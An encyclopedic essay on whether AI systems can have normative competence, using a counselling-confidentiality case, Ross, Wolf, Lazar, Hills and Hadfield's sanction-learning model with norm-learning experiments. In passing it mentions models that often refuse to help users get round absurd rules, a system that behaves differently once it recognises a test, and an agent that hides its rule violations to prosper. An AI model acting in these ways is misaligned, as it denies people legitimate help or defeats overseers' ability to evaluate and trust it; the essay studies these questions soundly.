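# Can machines have normative competence? Whether AI systems can recognise duties and weigh principles

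## What normative competence means

Normative competence is the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, as the philosopher Seth Lazar defines it in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. Philosophers developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s to explain why people blame some wrongdoers and excuse others. Moral competence is the same ability applied to moral reasons, as distinct from legal, social or prudential ones. Interest in whether machines could have such competence grew with large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Lazar points out that AI systems already help to govern people and will do so more, and he thinks it imperative that systems in that role can apply rules reasonably and with attention to context.

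### The counselling case

Suppose a clinic runs a counselling assistant built on a language model and promises every client that conversations will stay confidential. One client writes that he cannot stop thinking about his former partner, whom he names, and that on Friday he will wait outside her office and hurt her. He asks the assistant not to tell anyone.

Two duties bear on what the assistant should do. The client spoke because the clinic had promised him secrecy, and it should keep that promise. But the woman is in danger, and nobody who could protect her knows about the plan. If the assistant keeps his secret, she may be harmed. If it alerts someone, it breaks the promise, and the client may never confide in a counsellor again. Human therapists have faced the same conflict. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana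 Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, but nobody warned her, and two months later the student killed her. The Supreme Court of California held in 1976 that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger, which can mean warning her.

To handle the clinic's case well, the assistant has to notice both duties, though the client's message does not label them. The promise was made six weeks earlier, and the threat could be a figure of speech. An assistant alert to only one duty would report either every dark remark or nothing at all. The assistant then has to weigh the duties in this case. The client gave a name, a place and a day, so the danger counts for more than it would after a vague outburst. A smaller breach, such as calling the clinic's duty psychologist, might protect the woman with less harm to the client than calling the police. Finally,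 the assistant has to act on its judgement, because describing both duties well and then carrying on with the session would not protect the woman.

A *reason* is a fact that counts for or against an act. The clinic promised secrecy, which is a reason not to tell anyone, but the client has named a woman, a place and a day, which is a reason to tell someone. A *norm* is a standard, written or unwritten, for what one ought to do, believe or avoid. Examples include confidentiality, which counsellors' professional bodies have written down, and taking a frightened person seriously, which nobody needed to write down. The fact that a group holds a norm does not settle what anyone has reason to do, and the philosopher Derek Parfit separated two senses of "normative" on this basis. Even if everyone at the clinic enforced a practice of never contacting outsiders, there could still be decisive reason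 to break it on Thursday night.

A *rule* is an explicit instruction that either applies to a case or does not. For example, the clinic might tell its assistant to pass every threat against an identifiable person to the duty psychologist within an hour. If a message counts as such a threat, the rule settles what the assistant must do. A *principle*, such as "keep confidences" or "prevent serious harm", is a general consideration for or against an act that must be weighed against others. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made roughly this distinction in 1967. One of his examples was an 1889 New York case in which a grandson had poisoned his grandfather to secure an inheritance. Read as a rule, the statute on wills gave him the estate, but the judges refused it to him on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. The law does not always follow that principle. For instance,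 a trespasser who has crossed a field for long enough gains a right to keep crossing it.

Confidentiality and the prevention of harm are also *pro tanto duties*, which have weight whenever they apply but can be outweighed by other duties. The British philosopher W. D. Ross introduced the idea under the name "prima facie duty", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls it the most innovative element of his theory. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argued that the utilitarian claim that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure rests on a broader assumption, that whatever produces the most good is right. He rejected that assumption. He thought a promise binds because of the past act of making it, whatever good or ill will come of keeping it.

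Ross listed several such duties but did not think the list complete. *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, a teaching summary, gives fidelity to promises, both implicit and explicit, reparation for wrongs one has done, and gratitude for what others have done for one. His list also includes justice and beneficence, the duty to improve the lives of other people. The clinic's confidentiality comes under fidelity, and the woman's protection most naturally under beneficence. Ross held that a reflective person can see that the general duties are true, much as one sees the truth of an axiom of geometry. He claimed no such certainty about which duty takes priority in a particular situation, because one has to judge each case separately and can judge badly.

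The Latin term "prima facie" is misleading because it suggests a duty that may vanish on closer inspection. The duty to keep a promise is real even when something more urgent overrides it, so many philosophers now say "pro tanto", meaning "to that extent". *What Are Prima Facie Duties?* accepts that much of Ross's own explanation is misleading, but argues that the underlying idea is clear and coherent. It recommends restating the idea using the modern concept of a reason, which Ross lacked.

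To apply the clinic's one-hour rule, the assistant only has to classify the message, but to weigh duties it has to judge how much each one counts on these facts, which is not fixed in advance. If the client had laughed while making the same threat about a colleague who ate his lunch, the wording might still trigger the rule, but the danger would count for almost nothing. If the clinic's promise had contained an exception for danger to others, as counsellors' promises commonly do, it would give little or no reason for silence, and there would be hardly any conflict to resolve. An outweighed duty also leaves the person who overrides it with further obligations, whereas a rule that does not apply creates none. In Ross's own example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose breaks the promise to prevent a serious accident, but still feels compunction and still owes it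 to the friend to make up for it somehow. An assistant that alerts the psychologist would likewise owe it to the client to tell him so honestly, and to pass on no more than the danger requires. Rules do have the advantage that anyone can check afterwards whether the assistant followed them, which is not true of weighing.

### Why people excuse those who lack it

Philosophers long treated moral responsibility as a question about what free will is and whether anyone could have it if earlier events determine later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* says the literature has since taken up questions that arise whatever one thinks about determinism, including whether a person needs moral competence before others can rightly blame her.

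Susan Wolf gave the question its best-known example in 1987. Harry Frankfurt had argued that people act freely when they act on desires they want to act on. Wolf imagined JoJo, the beloved son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up in his father's company and learns to rule as he does. JoJo sends people to prison or to torture on a whim, and on reflection he is wholly content with his desires. By Frankfurt's test he is as free as anyone. Yet Wolf doubted that he is responsible for his actions, because his upbringing left him unable to see that they are wrong. In the terms of her book *Freedom within Reason* (1990), he lacks the ability to recognise the True and the Good and to act in the light of them. Wolf accepted that her view treats praise and blame differently. A person who does right for the right reasons deserves praise even if she could not have done otherwise, but a wrongdoer deserves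 blame only if he could have done right.

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace divided normative competence into the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's conduct by them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza drew a similar distinction in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) but set a different standard for each part. Receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, must be regular enough for an observer to understand the pattern. A counsellor who recognised a threat against a man as a reason to act, but never a threat against a woman, would not meet this standard. Reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices, need only be weak, meaning that the person would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one situation. Fischer and Ravizza defended this lower standard by arguing that someone who can react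 to one such reason can also react to others.

These accounts explain familiar excuses. People don't blame a toddler for repeating a secret, or resent a man with advanced dementia for insulting his nurse. To blame someone is to hold her to a demand, and it is unfair to hold people to demands they cannot understand or meet. H. L. A. Hart, writing on punishment, described this as a matter of capacity and fair opportunity. Criminal lawyers recognise both parts of the ability, understanding a demand and acting on it. The English judges who framed the modern insanity defence in 1843 asked whether the accused knew what he was doing and knew that it was wrong. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 also excuses a defendant whose illness left him without substantial capacity to conform his conduct to the law. A person who has the ability but fails to use it is not excused, so a single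 bad decision does not prove incompetence.

T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert reject the condition. They argue that a wrongdoer who cannot recognise moral reasons can still treat his victims with contempt, and that they may fairly blame him for it. The dispute matters less when the agent is a machine, because a clinic choosing an AI assistant wants to know whether it can rely on the assistant and doesn't need to settle whether anyone could resent it.

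Writers on AI often run those questions together. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) separate three ideas that the phrase "a moral machine" blurs. Moral competence is the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and reach fitting judgments. Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. An entity has moral status if others can wrong it. Unlike Lazar's definition of competence, theirs does not include action. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) found the older debate stuck between two camps. The "standard" view holds that an agent needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness. "Functionalists" require only the behaviour and reactions that people ordinarily take as signs of those capacities. Several authors in the standard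 camp hold that moral competence also depends on consciousness, because they think nobody can assess a situation morally without compassion or other moral feelings. Functionalists reply that people cannot inspect one another's feelings either, and attribute moral agency to each other based on what they can observe. Behdadi and Munthe propose setting this dispute aside and asking how far people should include machines in practices that normally presuppose a responsible agent.

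### Two distinctions made for AI systems

An assistant may give the right answer in the counselling case without having a good reason for it. Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, therefore distinguished moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," May said. He does not believe current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

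The distinction between competence and performance comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, as Freire and colleagues note. Chomsky called a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language "competence" and the use of that knowledge in actual speech "performance". In humans, we can usually infer competence from performance, because a person who handles many hard cases well has almost certainly understood something. Freire and colleagues object to making the same inference for language models, since a model might reproduce an answer from its training text. Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem.

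Earlier results give the worry some support. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues, which found that language models could beat human scores on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. The researchers could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording the case without changing its moral content. The models of 2022 were far weaker than today's, so the study provides little evidence about present systems, but it does show that a model can score highly without grasping the relevant facts. Researchers have since proposed different things to measure. Kilov and colleagues score how a model identifies, weights and combines the relevant features of a case, and they use trained ethicists for comparison. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes dropping the human baseline and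 looking for structural conditions that any competent judge would have to meet, whatever its values.

Even when an assistant's answers are good, a clinic has reason to care whether it is competent. Haas and colleagues argue that evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence for reliable performance at scale. A clinic can test an assistant on a few hundred conversations, but will then use it in many thousands that no tester imagined. If the assistant alerted the psychologist in testing because the client had named a victim, the clinic has some reason to expect an alert when the next client names one in unfamiliar words. It has no such reason if the word "Friday" triggered the alert.

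Lazar distinguishes analytical competence from practical competence. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which acts they support, while practical competence is the disposition to do those acts. People can have either without the other. Someone may see exactly what she ought to do and be disinclined to do it, while someone else may reason poorly about morality but reliably do the decent thing. For the second person, explicit deliberation might even be what Bernard Williams called "one thought too many". Lazar says that his own laboratory has so far studied mostly analytical competence. He notes that people who want to behave better do not usually start with a doctorate in moral philosophy, and he calls it a bet that progress in analytical competence will carry over to conduct.

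The two distinctions are independent. An assistant could write an excellent analysis of the client's message because it had absorbed many similar analyses. It would have performed well on an analytical task, but its competence would still be in doubt. Another assistant could alert the psychologist at the right moments but be unable to explain why. Whether the second assistant is competent by the standard of Haas and colleagues depends on what triggers the alerts. If they come when someone is in danger and stop when nobody is, however the client phrases things, then the assistant is responding to morally relevant facts even though it cannot state them.

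### How training shapes a language model

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, engineers have the model predict each next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. The model gives every possible next token a probability. A training program then computes the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The loss does not distinguish good advice from bad, since a blackmailer's words in a novel and a passage in a nursing textbook are both tokens to predict. Lazar nonetheless thinks that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding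 at this stage. He considers it an open puzzle why they learn good moral reasoning from text that contains so much bad moral reasoning.

The second stage turns people's preferences into a number. Raters read two answers to the same message and choose the better one, and engineers train a separate model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that fits those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))), so equal scores give each answer an even chance, and an answer that leads by two points is preferred about 88 per cent of the time. In the third stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the language model to raise its scores, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Engineers use "optimisation" to mean adjusting a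 system so that a numerical score of its outputs rises. Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used human feedback in a related way for Sparrow, an early chatbot. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* reports that they trained classifiers to recognise when Sparrow had broken a rule of conduct. Developers have since varied the method, for instance by having another model judge the answers against written principles. A reward model would give a reply to the client in the counselling case a single score, whatever the raters thought about his privacy and the woman's safety.

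The debate over machine competence is mostly about what this training can produce, rather than how it works, and it centres on three questions. The first is whether the assistant notices both duties when neither the client nor the clinic points them out. The second is whether it weighs them, so that its answer changes with the facts that matter but not with the wording alone. The third is whether, if it alerts the psychologist, it does so because the woman is in danger or because the message resembles others for which an alert received a high score.

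## The view that competence lies in what a system can do

Some philosophers and social scientists define normative competence by a list of abilities. Anything with those abilities counts as competent, even a machine that feels nothing, so a particular machine's competence can be tested. These writers disagree about what belongs on the list. Lazar treats responding to reasons as central, while the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and her collaborators give that place to finding out which norms a community enforces and living under them. Someone can have one of these abilities without the other. A newcomer might recognise a group's norms perfectly and never ask whether they deserve respect, while a fine moral reasoner might not notice that she has broken one by answering her phone.

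### Responding to reasons

Lazar divides moral competence into a local and a global part. Local competence is reasoning well about a single case. The reasoner picks out the morally relevant features, connects them with reasons, and combines the reasons into an argument for a sensible conclusion. In the counselling case, the relevant features include the clinic's promise, the named woman, and the fact that nobody who could protect her knows of the plan. Connecting features with reasons takes judgement because one fact can bear on both sides. The client's plea not to tell anyone shows how much he relies on the promise, but it also suggests he means what he says about Friday. Lazar does not require flawless logic, though he counts self-contradiction against a reasoner. He is increasingly confident that AI systems already have the analytical side of local competence.

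Global competence concerns how judgements about many cases fit together, and Lazar looks for consistency, robustness and coherence. Consistency means giving the same answer to the same input. Language models do not always do this, because they usually choose each word partly at random. Suppose a model's single answers to the client vary, but the majority verdict of twenty answers is always the same. Lazar asks whether the variation makes the model incompetent or whether the majority verdict is its true answer. For a clinic, this depends on how its software uses the model. A client who receives one answer bears the full risk of the variation, whereas software that collects twenty answers and acts on the majority gives him more consistent advice.

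Robustness means giving the same answer when only something morally irrelevant changes, as when Friday becomes Tuesday or the client pays the assistant a compliment. Coherence is harder to pin down because it concerns cases that differ in morally relevant ways. The assistant might break a confidence when one client threatens to slash a stranger's tyres, but keep it when another threatens to hit a colleague. Each verdict might have a plausible argument behind it, but the two make little sense together. Lazar does not think the first verdict should determine the second. He follows the political philosopher John Rawls, who described moral thinking as adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. An assistant that noticed the mismatch could change its mind about the tyres, or find a difference between the cases that explains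 why the verdicts differ.

Lazar regards coherence as the frontier for AI moral reasoning. Current models can easily justify either side of a problem, so a clinic can infer little from one good justification about what its assistant will do next week. If the assistant's justifications also have to fit together across hundreds of cases, the clinic can start to use them to predict its judgements, including those about situations unlike anything in its training. His group's tests found less coherence in current models than earlier research had suggested. Lazar answers the objection that people are seldom coherent either by arguing that human lapses matter less, because courts, colleagues and neighbours catch many of them, and that there is no reason to limit what we ask of machines to what humans can do.

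Coherence alone would not be enough, since an assistant could treat every client with the same contempt. Lazar therefore also asks whether its answers are reasonable, and deliberately does not ask whether they are the true ones. Following Rawls, he assumes that people in liberal democracies disagree about deep moral questions. An answer counts as reasonable if it falls within a socially acceptable range and is well reasoned. An assistant that called the duty psychologist at once could pass, and so could one that first told the client that it had to call. An assistant that called because it found the client tiresome would fail, although it did the same thing as the first. The tester therefore does not have to settle whether moral questions have objectively right answers.

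Lazar's test also lets in views that many people would find unpleasant. His example is a thoroughgoing libertarian who builds morality around selfish non-interference. Philosophers call such a view "suberogatory", meaning that it is permissible but poor. Lazar accepts this for ordinary people but doubts that it is good enough for very powerful systems. Still, he does not want to align those systems with one demanding conception of moral truth, because such a "loving machine god" should terrify anyone who does not share it. He would rather treat them like a state, whose actions need a justification that the people subject to it cannot reasonably reject. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in a clinic, where an assistant committed to non-interference might well conclude that what happens outside the woman's office is not its concern. A clinic that uses Lazar's test would therefore have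 to allow its assistant a narrower range of views than society allows citizens.

### Acting from principles

Rawls also described a more demanding kind of competence. He held that a full and equal member of society needs two "moral powers", the first of which is a capacity for a sense of justice. Someone with this power can understand and apply principles of justice, and act from them rather than merely in accordance with them. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a machine without feelings could in principle have this power. They interpret it broadly, as a general ability to form judgements and limit one's actions in light of many kinds of moral norm.

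Understanding, in Rawls's sense, takes no philosophical training. Citizens learn at school what the principles are and what general beliefs about people and institutions support them. Applying a principle means, for instance, working out whether a proposed policy would violate some group's basic liberties. An examiner could test a machine on both understanding and applying principles. Acting *from* a principle looks harder because it seems to require the right motive, which may seem to require an inner life.

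Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer by asking why Rawls drew the distinction. He wanted to exclude people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and will defect as soon as the balance of power shifts. Rawls called an arrangement between such people a *modus vivendi*, which breaks easily. On this reading, to act from a principle is to have a reliable disposition to keep to it in all circumstances, even when breaking it would be advantageous. A machine could have such a disposition, and researchers can test for it more directly than they can in people. They could, for example, place the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it proposes the same terms. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently outside it. They also point out that Kant thought people could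 never be certain of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand proof from machines that people cannot give.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that any current system has the first moral power. They doubt that present language models will come to have it without deliberate changes in design, partly because the moral powers belong to someone who persists over a life, while a running copy of a model may last for minutes. But they think frontier models already show considerable normative competence. These models can explain the main theories of justice well enough to pass a graduate examination, pick out the relevant features of new cases, and govern their behaviour by a long written constitution. They conclude that the possibility they defend is "already partially realized". Most of the abilities they list concern understanding and applying principles. There is less evidence that models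 act from principles, since following a constitution in ordinary conversations does not show what a model would do if it stood to gain by breaking it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar may also read "acting from" too generously. Among the mechanisms that could make a machine's commitment robust, they include software that monitors an agent and blocks any proposed action that breaks the rules. A cashier whose guard seizes his wrist whenever he reaches into the till will never steal from it, but nobody would say that he acts from honesty. They could answer that the monitor is part of the agent, much as a conscience is part of a person. That seems right only if the monitor itself responds to the reasons behind the rules. They do mention a better kind of evidence, from research that alters a model's internal activity to find out which premises caused its conclusion. If a principle of justice were among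 the causes, the machine's conduct would depend on that principle in a way that the cashier's conduct does not depend on honesty.

### Understanding why an act is wrong

A person can know that an act was wrong because a trustworthy friend told her so, and still have no idea why. In work published from 2009 onwards, the philosopher Alison Hills argued that this person lacks moral understanding, and that such understanding consists largely of abilities. Someone who understands why an act was wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude that the act was wrong from the facts that made it wrong, and can identify those facts when told only that it was wrong. She can also do both in similar cases.

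Suppose the clinic's assistant would be wrong to keep the client's secret, because a woman is in danger and nobody who could protect her knows. An assistant that understood this explanation should reach the same verdict about a client who mentions that he has loosened the bolts on his brother's ladder, although his message contains no former partner, no Friday and no stated wish to hurt anyone. It should give up the verdict about the woman's case if it learns that the police already know of the plan and have moved her somewhere safe. Hills's requirement that understanding extend to similar cases is therefore the most useful one for distinguishing understanding from imitation. A model could have absorbed a good explanation of the Tarasoff case from its training text, but that explanation would not mention ladders, so the model could not judge the second case just by repeating it.

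Hills even thinks that a person can have understanding without knowledge. A student might learn from an accurate textbook that Stalin killed millions of people, when she could easily have picked up a worthless one instead. Many philosophers would say that she does not know what Stalin did, because she was lucky in her choice of book. Hills thinks she can still understand why he was evil, since her belief is correct and she can draw the right conclusions from it. If Hills is right, this helps the case for machines. Language models learn from text that mixes good and bad moral reasoning, and some luck in what they learned from it would not by itself rule out understanding.

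Most of the abilities Hills describes are things a system does with information, so a system could have them without any experience. Following an explanation is one of them. People often feel it when an explanation "clicks", but a teacher checks whether a student has followed by setting another problem, not by asking about the feeling. Reciting an explanation doesn't count as giving it in one's own words, but a model that can explain the same point to a child and to a judge is not reciting. Hills also assumes that people believe what they understand, and philosophers dispute whether language models believe anything. On some accounts, a belief is just a state that plays a certain role in guiding inference and action, and on those accounts a machine could have beliefs.

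Experience is a stronger candidate for something machines lack. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) that Hills's conception is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-personal experience matters for achieving moral understanding. Sliwa thinks moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. Someone whose therapist once reported her may see something in a broken confidence that no explanation had conveyed. Experience may be only one way to acquire such an ability, in which case a machine could acquire it from many accounts by people who had the experience. But if some of what she sees is available only to those who have lived through it, a system without experience would lack that part, however well it explained the rest.

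Hills's list also covers little about deciding what to do next. An assistant might explain in an incident report why its silence was wrong, and an hour later promise a new client secrecy without exceptions. It would have understood why the act was wrong but missed how that bears on its own conduct. This is a failure of practical competence, and nothing about it suggests that the missing ability requires experience. Some philosophers would add that a person must accept the principle as a standard for herself.

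### Living under a community's norms

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define normative competence as the computational ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that drew them, and adjust future actions accordingly. Their definition does not mention reasons. A sanction can be any penalty for behaviour, from mockery to a lost contract. They have in mind AI agents that carry out tasks in the world with little supervision. An agent choosing suppliers for a shop will face questions its instructions don't cover, such as whether to drop a supplier whom many people on social media accuse of not paying taxes. In such cases, people look to the norms around them, which are also incomplete and keep changing. For this reason,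 Hadfield argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient, and that AI systems have to adapt as human normative systems change.

The definition rests on a theory of where norms come from, which Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models how rational agents can deter wrongdoing without a central enforcer. The paper cites medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe as communities that seem to have kept legal order in roughly this way. Other scholars had tended to explain the rule of law either by government penalties for wrongdoers or by a natural preference for fairness and keeping rules. Hadfield and Weingast object that the first explanation ignores places without a government to impose penalties, and that the second does not explain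 where those preferences come from.

An invented example shows the problem such places had to solve. A wool merchant has twenty customers, each worth 10 coins to him, and can gain 100 coins by delivering short weight to one of them. If only the cheated customer leaves, he loses 10 coins and still profits, but if fifteen of the twenty refuse to deal with him, he loses 150, which is more than he gained. However, each customer who refuses gives up profitable business, and refusing achieves nothing unless enough others do the same. Customers therefore need a motive to accept that loss and confidence that the others will regard the same delivery as cheating.

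A *classification institution* solves the second difficulty by labelling acts as punishable or not, with labels that everyone knows. In a modern state it may be a court or a legislature, while in a small band of foragers it may be just group discussion and gossip. Members then engage in *third-party punishment*, in which people who were not harmed themselves punish according to the shared label rather than their private sense of grievance. Once enough people do this reliably, self-interested members avoid acts labelled punishable. Hadfield and Weingast call the resulting stable pattern a normative social order. In this model, a group's behaviour produces its norms, so they do not need to exist beforehand.

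Nobody has settled why people take on the burden of punishing. As the Knight First Amendment Institute paper explains, humans may have an innate taste for it, or groups may enforce a further norm requiring members to punish. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that punishing signals continued support for the order and so helps prevent its collapse. In their model, independent punishers can coordinate only if the classifications are, among other things, stable, clear, general and neutral. Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller had long treated these features as part of the rule of law. Hadfield and Weingast recommend them because they keep the order stable, whether or not the order is just.

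The Knight First Amendment Institute paper then connects competence with Adam Smith's *impartial spectator*. Smith thought that a moral person, before acting, considers how a fair-minded and well-informed imaginary observer would judge her. She wants to avoid deserving blame, not just being blamed. An agent that is only competent, in the paper's sense, might hide its violations and prosper. The paper therefore adds a second property, *compliance*, and measures its absence by "sanction regret", the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those a fully norm-following agent would. If a norm-following supplier commits one punishable act in a year and the AI agent commits nine, of which seven go unnoticed, the agent's regret is eight, leaving aside a discount for later acts. Counting the unnoticed acts reflects Smith's concern with conduct that nobody sees. But the measure still takes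 the community's labels as given, whereas Smith's spectator can judge the whole community to be wrong.

### Inferring a norm from rebukes

The paper treats the agent's task as one of learning under uncertainty. The agent begins with probabilities for the different norms that a community might enforce and revises them as it watches. Suppose a machine in a clinic's waiting room can place phone calls for patients, and nobody has told it whether the room has a norm against them. It starts with a probability of 0.2 that there is one. If there is, a call draws a rebuke with probability 0.6, because people often let things pass. If there isn't, a call draws a rebuke with probability 0.05, perhaps from someone in a bad mood. A woman takes a call, and a man tells her off. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a norm against calls is

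(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75.

The machine uses this figure as its starting point when a second caller gets the same treatment:

(0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.05) = 0.45 / 0.4625 ≈ 0.97.

Each rebuke multiplies the odds of the norm by 12, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.05. A call that draws no rebuke multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, so it takes roughly three such calls to cancel one rebuke. The arithmetic is the same whether the machine placed the call or watched somebody else place one, but it incurs no penalty by watching. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper accounts for this penalty in its formal standard. An agent counts as competent to within a margin ε if its results across the communities it might enter are at most ε worse than those of an agent that knew the norms from the start. No learner can reduce ε to zero where the only way to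 discover a norm is to break it and be punished.

The calculation assumes that the rebukes were about the calls. If both callers were also shouting, "no phone calls" and "no shouting" may predict the rebukes equally well. To distinguish the two rules, the machine has to see whether people rebuke somebody who speaks quietly into a phone, or who shouts without one. Working out which behaviour drew the rebuke is the attribution step in the definition, and two recent experiments by groups that include Hadfield suggest that language models have difficulty with it.

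In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into a simulated place such as a café, where it had errands to run among five to nine other agents. Each community enforced one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as using a particular exit or queuing in a zigzag, so that no model could already know the norm from its training text. An agent that broke the norm got a red X that all could see. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer had to complete new errands without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, managed this 55.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was.

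The models departed from Bayes' rule by learning most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching agents behave acceptably. In one run GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then watched 173 moves break this supposed norm without penalty, and dropped the belief only after it was penalised for a move of its own. Every real violation in NormGym draws a penalty, so the first of those moves should have been enough to rule the norm out. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or on both that and their own experience. The human score of 88 per cent is based on the best performance Li and colleagues observed for each norm, so it does not show how well people typically do. Their café is also simpler than a real one, where many violations go unpunished, although a newcomer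 to a real café can ask what she did wrong.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested attribution more directly. A newcomer model joined a group of models discussing exam questions. Members shared their reasoning only with models that followed a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and gave everyone else the answer "No response." The researchers then gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced. Newcomers that learned the norm tended to copy the quirks as well, even when the quirk was to open with a sonnet and the newcomer had only 200 words for its whole answer. Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a disadvantage for them.

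These results may reflect particular models and set-ups more than language models in general. The newcomer in Wynn and colleagues' study was a small model, though larger ones helped it to infer the norm and edit its answers. Li and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-5.6 Sol, using eight norms they picked because the model had already mastered them. They gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. Because of how the norms were picked, the check shows that a strong model can tell a habit from a norm, but not how often it does.

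### When the norm is unjust

The waiting-room calculation works the same way whether or not the norm is a good one. In Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, a Black passenger who sat in the front seats of a city bus could expect a rebuke, and perhaps arrest. If that norm replaces the one against phone calls and the probabilities stay the same, two rebukes again raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.97. The inference would be correct, because Montgomery did enforce the norm. Enforcement can sustain almost any rule, as Wynn and colleagues note, and an agent that only detects, attributes and adjusts will learn to follow whichever rule it finds.

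Hadfield and her co-authors can reply that someone can predict a norm without approving of it. Rosa Parks knew what Montgomery's norm was when she refused to give up her seat, and a reformer needs norm inference as much as a conformist does. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper also lists the ability to tell a mistake from a deliberate deviation meant to contest a norm among those a competent agent needs. It stresses that larger communities limit what smaller ones may enforce. Segregation on Montgomery's buses ended in roughly this way in 1956, when the federal courts held it unconstitutional.

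The reply works less well where the larger community is also unjust. The US Supreme Court upheld segregation in 1896 and did not reverse course until 1954. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of her work, Hadfield says that human values "are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium". If so, an agent that contests one equilibrium can appeal to another, but it is unclear what it could appeal to when all of them agree. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper treats the equal worth of persons as a mark of specifically democratic orders, and the model of classification and punishment would work just as well without it. This problem is more serious because the paper favours having AI agents join in third-party punishment. During the Montgomery bus boycott, insurers cancelled policies on cars that carried Black residents to work. If an AI agent at one of those firms had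 learned the local norms and helped to enforce them, it would have cancelled the policies too.

Lazar answers more directly that the enforcement of a norm gives a passenger a prudential reason to keep it, since she may want to avoid jail, but gives nobody a moral reason to help enforce it. He counts recognising when a rule lacks authority as part of normative competence, and his group found that current models are bad at this and often refuse to help users get round absurd or unjust rules. But his own test depends partly on whether an answer falls within a socially acceptable range, and segregation was socially acceptable among white residents of Montgomery in 1955. Lazar could reply that "acceptable" means acceptable among people who regard one another as free and equal, which is close to how Rawls used the word "reasonable". The test would then exclude segregation anywhere, at any time,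 but it would rely on a moral premise about equality that the tester has to defend and that Hadfield and Weingast designed their model to do without.

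## The view that competence requires endorsing a norm

The machine in the waiting room calculated a 0.97 probability that the room had a norm against phone calls, so it could predict rebukes and avoid them. Some philosophers think this is only part of competence, because the calculation gives the machine no reason of its own not to call. A person who *endorses* a norm takes it as a reason for her own conduct, not only as a fact about what others expect. Several philosophers argue that no machine can endorse a norm.

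### Knowing a norm and holding it

H. L. A. Hart distinguished between external and internal points of view on rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Someone who watches a road junction for a month without knowing what traffic lights are for can learn that cars usually stop when the light turns red, and that other drivers hoot at those that don't. This observer has the external point of view. The drivers have the internal point of view, because they treat the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who drives on, themselves included. The observer may predict their behaviour very well, but he has missed that they treat the light this way.

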